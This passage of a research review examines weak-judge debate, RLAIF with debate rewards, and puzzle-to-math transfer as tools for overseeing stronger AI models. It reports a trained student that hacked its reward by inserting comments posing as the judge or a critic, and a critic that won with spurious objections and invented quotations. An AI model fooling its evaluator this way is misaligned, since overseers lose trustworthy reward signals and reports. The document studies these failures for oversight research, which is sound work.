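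To see whether stronger debaters help judges, Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters by how often they won. Judges were slightly more accurate with higher-rated debaters on the information tasks, but there was no clear trend on the skill tasks. The main judge was again Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was at least as capable as every debater, so most of these matches didn't test weak supervision. A second set with Gemini 1.0 Pro as the judge gave somewhat similar results. These matches can't confirm or refute Engels and colleagues' estimate that a judge 400 points behind would succeed about 52% of the time.

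*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) proposes that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a test with two judge sizes and two sets of instructions, scores with debate stayed within 0.014 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, while scores with consultancy varied with the judge's own ability. The critic and the judge shared a base model, so the test covers only small gaps between them. Still, the proposal implies that whether debate helps depends on the difference in their judging accuracy, which an experimenter could measure before any debate.

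### Debate as a training reward

Prompting models to argue does not show what happens when they are trained to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used a weak judge's verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The student was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition. The student began slightly below the judge's own solving accuracy of 67% and soon passed it, so the gap between them grew during each run.

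In the ordinary version, the judge read the student's solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The student's reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, a second copy of the student wrote a critique before the vote, and its reward was the share of votes against. Neither reward used the correct answers. Both copies shared the same weights, so one model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions.

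| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues describe debate as recovering 45% of the performance gap. They measure the gap from the score of the student trained by the judge alone, and debate gained 2.1 of a possible 4.7 points. The 45% is a rough figure because the gap is so small. Burns and colleagues define performance gap recovered (PGR) from the supervisor's score, which is 66.7% here. By that definition, PGR would be about 0.56 with the judge alone and 0.76 with debate.

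The results after the peak matter more than the 2 points. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while the student's accuracy fell, because the student had learned to fool the judge by inserting comments written as if by the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts remained about as closely related to the truth as before. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak would be valuable even if the peak were no higher.

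Debate did not make the critic honest. Early in training, it often confirmed that correct solutions were correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to. It pointed out steps that the student had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also left less room to explain a subtle mistake. In a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, the student's accuracy rose, but the critic also learned to win with spurious objections.

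To widen the gap further, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Training then went wrong sooner. Adding a third turn, in which the student answered the critique, brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the normal judge and one critique. The extra turn had made no difference with the normal judge. The weaker judge therefore gained more from a longer debate, but the comparison covers only two judge strengths, and the weaker judge was the same model under a handicap. The debates also got worse, with the critic inventing quotations from the solution and the student replying in capital letters.

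A separate test points to the same limit as the logic debates from 2024. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when Kenton and colleagues trained it with correct answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

The task may have made the judge's job harder than necessary. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution to a competition problem can reach the right answer despite a faulty step, so even after the critic exposed a real flaw, the judge might have had to solve the whole problem. A Knights and Knaves puzzle with one solution avoids this. If the critic shows that one islander's statement contradicts the proposed answer, the answer is wrong, and the judge needs to check only that statement.

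### Human judges and model judges

People may use a debate differently from the small models that stand in for them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, showed the same kind of debate to people and to eight language models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The table leaves out two small open models whose accuracy also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount.

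| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |

In the table, only the gains for GPT-5.2 and for people and the loss for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. People started below 50% partly because the researchers chose participants so that about half held a mistaken general belief about the topic. People who instead read a consultant's one-sided case went from 51% to 49%.

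The human result is less secure than the paper's title suggests. The percentages imply that 92 people read a debate and 80 heard a consultant. With 92 people, the margin of error on 57.6% is about 10 points, so their accuracy after the debate was not clearly better than a coin toss. The two groups also ended only 9 points apart, which could be chance in samples of this size. The debate group had started 10 points lower, which gave it more room to improve. (Across all its experiments, the study analysed 507 human judgments.)

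Most of the models probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they had little to learn from the debate and could still be persuaded to abandon a right answer. Carro and colleagues tried to create less knowledgeable judges by instructing the models to hold a mistaken view of each topic. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. But a model that has the right information and plays a misinformed role differs from one that lacks it. Part of the difference between the two models' results may reflect how strictly each followed its instructions.

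Adding judges helped only when the judges differed from one another. When panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed the debate, their accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, while the accuracy of panels drawn from five models rose from 58% to 64%. The mixed panels also had more varied personas, so the mix of models may not explain all of the improvement. In the panels of identical models, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

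Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is moderate. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4 might be too close to the debaters to benefit, and the small open models might be too weak to evaluate the arguments. The researchers call this explanation tentative because they used only one debater model and did not set the gap themselves. They ranked the models by public leaderboards, and people differ from models in much more than ability. Human judges also don't fit the pattern easily. They gained the most from debate, although Carro and colleagues presume that the gap between them and the debaters was the largest.

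The 2024 study comes closer to testing the idea, because it changed the judge while keeping the debaters and questions fixed. But its four judges came from three model families, and only two were both weaker than the debaters and able to use a debate. Arithmetic chains would allow a finer test. With the debaters fixed, an experimenter could use several judges from one family, measure how accurately each checks a single step, and see whether the benefit of debate peaks where the 40-step calculation predicts.

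## Does skill learned on puzzles carry over to other reasoning?

Because a program can write and check puzzles, even a weak supervisor can use them to train a strong student. This would be most valuable if the student also got better at work the supervisor can't check. Transfer experiments test for this by training a model only on puzzles and testing it on something else, usually mathematics. They don't test whether findings about supervision also carry over from puzzles to other work.

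If training on puzzles improves a model's mathematics, the model may have learned a way of reasoning that works for both. For example, assuming something and reaching a contradiction helps solve Knights and Knaves puzzles, and is also how the standard proof shows that the square root of 2 is irrational. But the model may instead have learned something much simpler, such as writing longer answers or putting the final answer where the grading program checks for it.

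### From grid puzzles to olympiad problems

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) ran a demanding test of whether skill learned on puzzles carries over. They took a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model that had learned to follow instructions but had not been through reinforcement learning, and trained it on four kinds of grid puzzle and no mathematics. In one, Bridges, the solver joins numbered islands so that each has as many bridges as its number.

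The starting model solved none of the puzzles, so reinforcement learning would have had almost no successes to reward. The researchers first fine-tuned it on worked solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek Reasoner, keeping only those with correct answers. They then trained two versions by reinforcement learning, using a program that scored the grids and gave partial credit for incomplete ones. One version also received a bonus for unusual correct solutions.

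The table shows the results on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems, and on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

| Training so far | OlymMATH-Hard, one attempt | OlymMATH-Hard, any of 32 | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, any of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 16% | 9.4% | 34.0% |
| Imitating puzzle solutions | 2.7% | 23% | 27.0% | 73.1% |
| Then ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29% | 29.6% | 75.4% |
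| Or reinforcement learning with the bonus | 3.2% | 36% | 28.5% | 76.7% |

The model solved 36% of OlymMATH-Hard problems at least once in 32 attempts, up from 16%. Its accuracy on a single attempt doubled, but only to 3.2%. On AIME 2025, nearly all the improvement came from imitating the puzzle solutions, and reinforcement learning added little.

The study is also limited as evidence about weak supervision because the worked solutions used in the imitation stage came from a stronger model. These solutions may mainly have taught the student to reason at length. Maniparambil and colleagues divided each solution the student wrote into short passages, and the average number per OlymMATH-Hard solution rose from 2.8 to 19.6 after this stage. Fine-tuning another copy of the student on equally long solutions from a different subject would show how much of the gain depended on puzzles.

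### What training added and what it removed

Maniparambil and colleagues sorted the passages into nine types to find out what the model had learned. Eight were reasoning operations (planning, setting up notation, listing cases, trying an assumption, calculating, checking, backtracking and summarising), and the ninth was for filler and formatting. Large language models labelled about 35,000 passages, and the researchers trained a smaller model on those labels to sort the rest.

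| Average per OlymMATH-Hard solution | Starting model | After imitation | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that try an assumption | 0.02 | 2.02 | 0.59 | 1.20 |
| Passages that backtrack | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Longest run of setup, calculation and checking | 1.39 | 3.17 | 6.63 | 4.14 |

After imitating puzzle solutions, the model began to try assumptions and abandon failed approaches in mathematics, which it had almost never done before. Ordinary reinforcement learning then doubled the length of its longest runs of setup, calculation and checking, but cut assumptions by about 70% and backtracking by 80%. On the training puzzles, both fell by at least 95%.

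The researchers suggest that the model had become good at choosing an approach to these puzzles, so trying alternatives rarely changed its reward. Losing the habit of trying alternatives would matter more on a hard mathematics problem, where the first approach often fails.

The bonus was meant to preserve that habit. Among the correct solutions to each puzzle, it gave slightly more reward to those the model would have been less likely to write before reinforcement learning. Wrong solutions earned no bonus.

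One OlymMATH-Hard problem shows the difference. It asks for the smallest value of

(2 + 5*y*)(3*x* + *z*)(*x* + 3*y*)(2*z* + 5) / *xyz*

for positive *x*, *y* and *z*. In one attempt, the model with ordinary reinforcement learning showed that the value can't be below 480. It noticed that the conditions for reaching 480 contradict one another, but gave 480 as its answer anyway. The model trained with the bonus first assumed that *x*, *y* and *z* were equal, which gave 784. It then tested that assumption, found that it didn't give a minimum, and worked out the correct answer, 241 + 44√30, or about 482.

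Such recoveries explain only a small part of the improvement, however. The model trained with the bonus produced 24 correct solutions to 16 problems that the ordinary version did not solve. Only three of the 24 contained an assumption and a backtrack close together. That is a higher rate than in its failed attempts at the same problems (8 of 488), but the other 21 successes must have come about differently. The researchers describe the analysis as a diagnostic tool, not proof of what caused each success.

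Puzzle accuracy was also a poor predictor of which version would do better at mathematics. The version with the bonus averaged 58% at its best on the puzzles, compared with 64% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

### What a score over 32 attempts can hide

Maniparambil and colleagues interpret the higher score over 32 attempts as a rise in the model's capability ceiling, meaning that it can now solve problems that were previously out of reach. But the score is also very sensitive to small changes in the chance of success. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 32 is

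1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>32</sup>

This is 28% when *p* is 1% and 62% when *p* is 3%. A small rise in the model's success rate on a problem it could already solve occasionally can therefore look like a new capability.

The counts of correct solutions suggest that this happened often. Out of 3,200 attempts at OlymMATH-Hard, 86 were correct after imitation, 91 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 104 with the bonus. The version with the bonus solved 16 problems that no other version solved, but it averaged only 1.5 correct solutions on each, so a second run would probably produce a different list. Similarly, the model solved 23 problems before ordinary reinforcement learning and 29 after it, but only 13 problems were solved both times.

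The advantage of the bonus over ordinary reinforcement learning could be due to chance. The bonus version solved 16 problems that the ordinary version missed, and missed 9 that the ordinary version solved. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time. The researchers also report the bonus version's results from the training step where it did best in mathematics, which makes a lucky result more likely.

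The overall rise from 16% to 36% is too large to dismiss in this way, but its exact size is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The paper reports 29 problems gained and 5 lost, which would be a net gain of 24, not the 20 implied by the percentages. One of its tables also lists no correct attempts for the starting model, although a 1.5% success rate over 3,200 attempts would be 48 correct.

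A student that finds the right answer once in 32 attempts is of little use to a supervisor without an answer key. Taking the most common answer would not help, because some wrong answer would usually appear more often than the right one.

### Earlier studies with weaker tests

Xie and colleagues reported transfer from Knights and Knaves to mathematics in 2025. Their Qwen model improved by 125% on AIME problems and by 38% on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), which are easier. These gains are relative, so 125% could mean a rise from 4% to 9% or from 20% to 45%, and the paper shows the underlying accuracies only in a graph. The model's answers also grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 during training, so longer reasoning may again explain some of the improvement.

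Xie and colleagues conclude that models trained with reinforcement learning generalize, while models fine-tuned on worked solutions mostly memorize. Their evidence is that a fine-tuned model did worse on slightly altered puzzles. In the OLMo study, by contrast, fine-tuning produced most of the transfer to AIME. The difference may come from the solutions used for fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues used the shortest correct solutions their own model had written, which would not have taught it to reason at greater length.

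Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *LogicPuzzleRL*, used reinforcement learning on seven kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, zebra puzzles, and Knights and Knaves. When they trained one model on all the puzzles together, its average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 44.5% to 48.2%.

| Test | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaokao 2024 (Chinese college entrance) | 33.0% | 47.3% | +14.3 |
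| AMC 2023 | 47.5% | 55.0% | +7.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 20.0% | +6.7 |
| MATH | 66.3% | 67.3% | +0.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.6% | 31.9% | −0.7 |
| GSM8K | 92.3% | 91.6% | −0.8 |
| Minerva-MATH | 26.5% | 24.3% | −2.2 |

(The changes use unrounded accuracies.)

The whole gain comes from the top three tests, which are small. Their percentages fit tests of 91, 40 and 30 questions, so the improvements amount to 13, 3 and 2 more correct answers. On the other four tests, accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points. The Gaokao result may well be real, but the AMC and AIME results could easily be noise.

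Skill learned on some of the individual puzzles did not transfer. Training only on zebra puzzles lowered the overall average slightly, to 44.0%, and accuracy on Minerva-MATH fell after training on any of the seven puzzles. Accuracy rose most on problems of medium difficulty and stayed flat or fell slightly on the easiest and hardest ones. Wong and colleagues do not name their starting model, so it is hard to judge how much mathematics was already in its training data.

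### From synthetic tasks to tool use

The Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) tested transfer on a larger scale with its model DeepSeek-V3.2. It used tasks for AI agents, which act by calling software tools. An AI agent wrote 1,827 small environments, each with a database, tools, tasks and a checking program. In one task, the model must plan a three-day trip without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, and choosing a more expensive hotel tightens the budget for meals. As with many puzzles, a valid plan is hard to find but easy to check.

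DeepSeek then ran reinforcement learning on these tasks alone, without letting the model write out long reasoning first. The model improved substantially on three tool-use tests, Tau2Bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, whose environments it had not trained on. Reinforcement learning on only coding and web search did not improve results on these tests. The type of training task therefore seems to have mattered, although DeepSeek shows these results only in a graph.

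The training tasks and the tests both require a model to call tools over many turns, so they have more in common than grid puzzles and mathematics do. The model may have learned general habits of tool use, such as how to request information and when to submit an answer. Those habits would still be useful to a developer, but they would not show that the model had become better at reasoning in general.

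### When puzzles help mathematics but not other puzzles

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found little sign that training a model on Knights and Knaves improves it at other logic puzzles. If the training had taught the model to reason better, it should have improved at those puzzles too. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 5,000 problems from one subject at a time and tested each version on every subject. The mixed puzzles in the table come from a collection of 36 types.

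| Training subject | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on Knights and Knaves | Gain on mixed puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 points | 9.0 points | 3.8 points |
| Science | 20.8 points | 3.6 points | 2.3 points |
| Knights and Knaves | 24.2 points | 76.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Mixed puzzles | 18.2 points | 12.8 points | 26.7 points |

Training on Knights and Knaves improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but it improved performance on the mixed puzzles only about an eighth as much as training on those puzzles did. Yang and colleagues suspect that pretraining explains the difference, as Rahman and colleagues suspected in their experiments with wrong rewards. In their explanation, the model already had mathematical skill that almost any reinforcement learning could draw out, but it needed practice on a particular kind of puzzle to become good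 at it.

Their science results point to an even simpler effect. The model began at about 10% on GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test where random guessing would score 25%, probably because it failed to give many of its answers in a usable form. Training on Knights and Knaves raised the score by 13 points to 21.5%, which is still below chance. The model could have made this gain by learning to give usable answers, without learning any science or becoming better at reasoning.

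Puzzle training also did not help a model that had already trained on mathematics. In a separate set of results, the model scored 82.8% on MATH-500 after mathematics alone and 82.2% after further training on Knights and Knaves. Further training on mixed puzzles lowered the score to 78.8%. If the model had learned a useful skill from puzzles that it had not learned from mathematics, its score should have risen, unless it was already near its limit on this test.

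Transfer can also depend on the subject tested. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that puzzle training improved mathematics but not coding.

### Gains from random rewards

The strongest evidence that training draws out existing skill comes from experiments in which the rewards contain no useful information. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues showed in 2025 that models such as Qwen2.5-Math can become substantially more accurate even when their rewards are random or wrong. A model can't learn which answers are right from random rewards, so the improvement must have another source.

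*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used three such rewards, following Shao and colleagues:

- A random reward gives each attempt a 50% chance of a point, whatever its answer.
- An inverted reward gives the point to wrong answers and withholds it from right ones.
- A majority-wrong reward takes an incorrect answer that the model often gives and rewards attempts that match it.

Researchers disagree about why these rewards can help. *Reasoning or Memorization?* examines contamination, where the model saw the test problems during pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* similarly argues that training activates memorised answers. It treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, but the model could have learned to answer some of them in another way.

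*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a different explanation. Training methods usually limit, or clip, how far one update can change the model. The paper finds that, with clipping, random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. A model that already tends towards a good method could then improve just by using it more consistently. The paper argues that its training data was not contaminated, because none of its datasets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but the model could still have seen the test problems earlier.

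Both explanations could apply to puzzle training. Correct rewards indicate which puzzle answers are right, but the model's mathematics score may rise for the same reason it rises with random rewards.

### Experiments that could settle the question

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to change one part of the training at a time and measure mathematics accuracy after each run. The table shows the result each explanation predicts.

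| Experiment | If puzzles teach reasoning | If training draws out existing skill |
|---|---|---|
| Same puzzles with random rewards | Little gain | Similar gain |
| Reward only for the answer's format | Little gain | Similar gain |
| Long puzzle solutions with faulty reasoning | Little gain | Similar gain |
| Puzzle training after mathematics training | Further gain | No further gain |
| Test on new problems with invented rules | Gain | Little gain |

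The random-reward run is the most important, and it has to use the same starting model because random rewards help only some models. If rewarding correct puzzle answers raised a model's mathematics score by 24 points and random rewards raised it by 18, only 6 points would depend on getting the puzzles right. None of the mathematics results from Maniparambil and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, or Wong and colleagues include such a run, so nobody knows how much of their gains depends on getting the puzzles right.

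Yang and colleagues ran the experiments closest to the last two, and both results favour the explanation that the model already had the skill. But they used only one small Qwen model. OLMo 3 would be a better choice for a repeat because its training data is public, so researchers could search it for the test problems.

The two explanations also overlap. Maniparambil and colleagues chose a starting model that already knew mathematics, and they attribute its improvement to better searching and checking rather than new mathematical knowledge. It is unclear whether the puzzle solutions taught the model to search and check or only led it to use skills it already had. The starting model almost never backtracked in its answers, but it may have been able to. A first test that needs no training would be to put a few long worked solutions in the starting model's prompt and see whether it starts to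 backtrack and solves more problems.

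## Do these tasks resemble open-ended work?

Puzzle training can improve a model's mathematics, but that is a transfer of skill. Researchers who use puzzles to study oversight need the relation between the capability gap and the success of supervision to be similar in other work. For example, if supervisors on logic puzzles start to fail when they are 30 points behind their students, researchers would like to know whether supervisors of legal or scientific work fail at about the same gap.

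### Why skill transfer is not enough

Suppose a supervisor solves 45% of a set of mathematics problems and a student solves 50%, and training on Knights and Knaves puzzles then raises the student to 70%. Skill has carried over from puzzles to mathematics, but we can't infer from this what would happen if the supervisor labelled mathematics problems for the student. That depends on the supervisor's mistakes in mathematics and on how readily the student copies them. The training has also widened the gap between the two from 5 points to 25, so it may have made the student harder to supervise.

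Findings about supervision could also carry over from puzzles to open-ended work even if skill does not. For example, a student might learn nothing about contract law from puzzles, but supervisors in both subjects might miss more mistakes as their students improve.

The best evidence that these findings can fail to carry over comes from two kinds of task that both have answer keys. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, the performance gap recovered (PGR) fell as the student model got larger in chess but rose on language tasks, so anyone predicting the language trend from the chess results would have got its direction wrong.

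A direct test would measure how effective supervision is on open-ended work at several capability gaps and compare the results with those for puzzles. This is difficult when nobody can score the work reliably. Researchers can instead ask which properties of a puzzle might affect the results, and whether open-ended work shares them.

### A single answer that a program can check

A puzzle answer can be checked against an answer key. A proof can reach a true conclusion and still fail because one step lacks support, so someone has to judge every step. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this. They collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. More than three quarters of the solutions were to open-ended problems. Annotators, most of them with advanced degrees in mathematics, spent over 500 hours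 marking the 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake or lacked enough justification. By this standard, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout.

Pandit and colleagues then had 29 models judge the steps. The weaker judges accepted nearly every step. The scores for Qwen2.5-72B, for example, imply that it accepted about 97% of right steps and about 85% of wrong ones. The difference between those rates, *J*, was therefore about 0.12. GPT-5 was the best judge, with a balanced accuracy of 87%.

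Zhou and colleagues found that judges catch fewer of a stronger model's mistakes on problems with answer keys, and the same pattern appeared in these proofs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged solutions from all three, and each caught Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes most easily. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the weakest of the three at solving the problems. This is some evidence that a finding about the capability gap can also hold without an answer key, though both studies included mathematics and this one compared solutions from only three models.

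Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model built to grade steps in mathematical solutions, scored 78.3 out of 100 at finding the first mistake on an earlier benchmark, but 37.3 on the new one. About a tenth of the problems on the earlier benchmark were open-ended. The new problems were also harder and the solutions came from stronger models, so the drop can't be attributed to open-endedness alone.

Pandit and colleagues take some encouragement from another result. Each of the three models judged its own steps correctly more often than it wrote correct steps, which suggests that checking is easier than solving. However, this comparison is a weak test, because a model can match its solving score without catching a single mistake. If it writes 60% of its steps correctly and accepts every one, 60% of its verdicts are right. It beats that score if it flags just a few more wrong steps than correct ones.

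### A complete statement of the problem

A Knights and Knaves puzzle contains all the information the solver needs, and it is clear when the solver has finished. Research requires choosing which hypotheses to test, deciding what evidence would settle the question, and recognising when an approach has failed.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model for tables is being given data that no longer resemble its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use and its own computing budget. The original authors graded the agents' papers on the conference's six-point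 scale, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken servers and ran hundreds of experiments. Their judgement was much worse than their engineering. The agent studying personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

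The agents also had AI reviewers and had to judge how much each objection mattered, which a student doesn't have to do when a program marks a puzzle answer wrong. A reviewer that could see only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in any round. It raised many of the flaws that the human authors later considered decisive, but listed them among numerous minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but kept the same basic design. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

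Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviews might be good enough to use as a training reward, but they caution that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approaches. However, repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

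The experiment shows that success at the checkable parts of a job can be a poor guide to success at the rest. The agents in this study had no score like PGR, which Anthropic's agents could try to raise. The experiment doesn't test weak supervision, because the human graders were better at the task than the agents.

### A supervisor with one known weakness

In a puzzle experiment, researchers can often describe the supervisor's weakness with one number, such as its accuracy on a single step of arithmetic. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found that this is much harder in other subjects. They assembled worked solutions in medicine, law, science, mathematics, programming and the invented language Lojban. Experts had checked the solutions and, for most of the flawed ones, recorded where the mistake was or what was wrong. The paper tested whether models could tell which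 solutions were flawed and identify the flaws.

GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling right answers from wrong ones on a set of difficult science questions, but clearly worse at naming the mistakes. The gap between the two models therefore depended on the kind of supervision. In naming flaws, o3-mini and Claude Opus 4 swapped places between programming and science, so if one supervised the other, the subject would determine which was the weaker model.

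People have uneven strengths too. On medical answers, a single clinician named the flaw 34% of the time, compared with 80% for the best model. In Lojban, a human expert did better than every model except o3, which did about as well. A general measure of ability, such as a public leaderboard rating, would not show these differences.

The hardest test used arguments about whether a program was correct, each of which reached the right verdict for a wrong reason. The best model named the flaw in 40% of these arguments and human experts in 26%, compared with 77% and 60% in a test where the verdicts were wrong too. The 40% figure lies outside the confidence interval printed beside it, so the exact value is uncertain. A checker that looked only at the verdict would have accepted all of these arguments, just as answer-only rewards accepted unsound solutions to Knights and Knaves puzzles.

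Some of the low scores may reflect disagreement among the experts about what the flaw was. Experts or instructed models also deliberately inserted many of the flaws, which may differ from the mistakes models make by accident. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't show how current frontier models would perform. The uneven pattern across subjects is more useful for choosing a supervisor.

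### Mistakes that the student can easily imitate

Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments probably make it too hard for students to copy their supervisors' mistakes. Future models will have learned from vast amounts of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a person would say. If people then label their training data, the easiest pattern to learn could be how a human rater would answer, including the errors. The students in these experiments had no comparable practice at predicting a small language model. Larger students agreed less often with their supervisors' mistakes, but this is encouraging only if the same would be true of human mistakes.

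In chess, for example, the students were pretrained on games by players rated 1800 or higher, which included little beginner play. The mistakes in their labels came from small language models, which play unlike human beginners. If the pretraining data had instead included millions of games by people of all levels, along with the players' ratings, a student trained on the moves of a player rated 1000 might soon recognise the style and imitate it, including the blunders.

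Researchers could test this by pretraining two chess models, one on strong players' games and one on games at every level, and then training both on labels from the same weak human players. If the model that had seen beginners' games copied more blunders, the published results would be too optimistic about human supervision. Burns and colleagues suggest a related check, which is to have eight- or nine-year-olds supervise current models and see whether the results look similar.

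Real supervisors may also repeat the same mistakes, so asking them several times may not help. Pandit and colleagues had a 20-billion-parameter model judge each proof many times with little reasoning, then took a majority vote on each step. Its score hardly changed with up to 16 votes, but rose from 60 to 71 when it was allowed to reason at length. Random label flips, which many puzzle experiments use, would mostly cancel out in such a vote.

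### A skill the student has already seen

Burns and colleagues' other main concern, which they call pretraining leakage, is that the student may have seen people perform the task during pretraining. In chess, the student's pretraining data included many games by good players, so the weak labels only had to indicate that the task was to find good moves. A future model might acquire superhuman skills without seeing them demonstrated, perhaps through reinforcement learning. Those skills might be harder for a weak supervisor to draw out.

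Their image experiment, in which the old classifier AlexNet labelled photographs, was a first attempt to remove this leakage. The students had learned from images without category labels, yet they clearly outperformed AlexNet. So prior demonstrations aren't always necessary, but recognising objects in photographs is very different from research or legal work.

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, is a better example of skill without demonstrations. It learned only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) asked whether the best human players could learn some of its ideas. They looked for recurring ideas in the program's internal calculations, kept those that seemed absent from human games, and found positions that illustrated each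 one.

Four grandmasters first tried to solve a set of these positions, then studied them with AlphaZero's preferred moves and continuations, and finally attempted new positions based on the same ideas. Three of the players were rated 2700 to 2800 and the fourth 2600 to 2700, according to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the study.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Reported gain |
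|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 points |

(The fourth player's counts imply a gain of about 9 points.)

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to that same square. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, so a later queen sacrifice works that would otherwise lose. A supervisor judging the first bishop move by ordinary principles could easily have marked it as a mistake, because it appears to waste time. The grandmaster solved none of four positions based on this idea before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

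Across all four players, the share of puzzles solved rose from 25% to 47%. The players improved on eight of the thirteen ideas, stayed level on three and got worse on two. These results are promising but may be inflated. No grandmaster attempted the second set without the lesson, so some of the gain may have come from learning to expect strange moves. The ideas were also unusually teachable, because tests on an earlier version of AlphaZero had removed nearly 98% of the candidates as too hard to teach.

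In this study the stronger party teaches the weaker one, the reverse of the usual roles, so it is relevant to a supervisor that could learn from its student before judging it. But the study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a player who learned a mistake from AlphaZero would have scored a point. To test supervision, researchers could show the grandmasters AlphaZero's move in some positions and a plausible inferior move in others, and see whether the lesson helped them tell the two apart.

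### When nobody can judge the result

The properties so far can all be tested on tasks where experts know the answer. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is about work that even experts judge poorly. The paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, examines a plan to have AI agents do the research needed to make later, more capable models safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the agents are not secretly trying to sabotage the work, the plan could still produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

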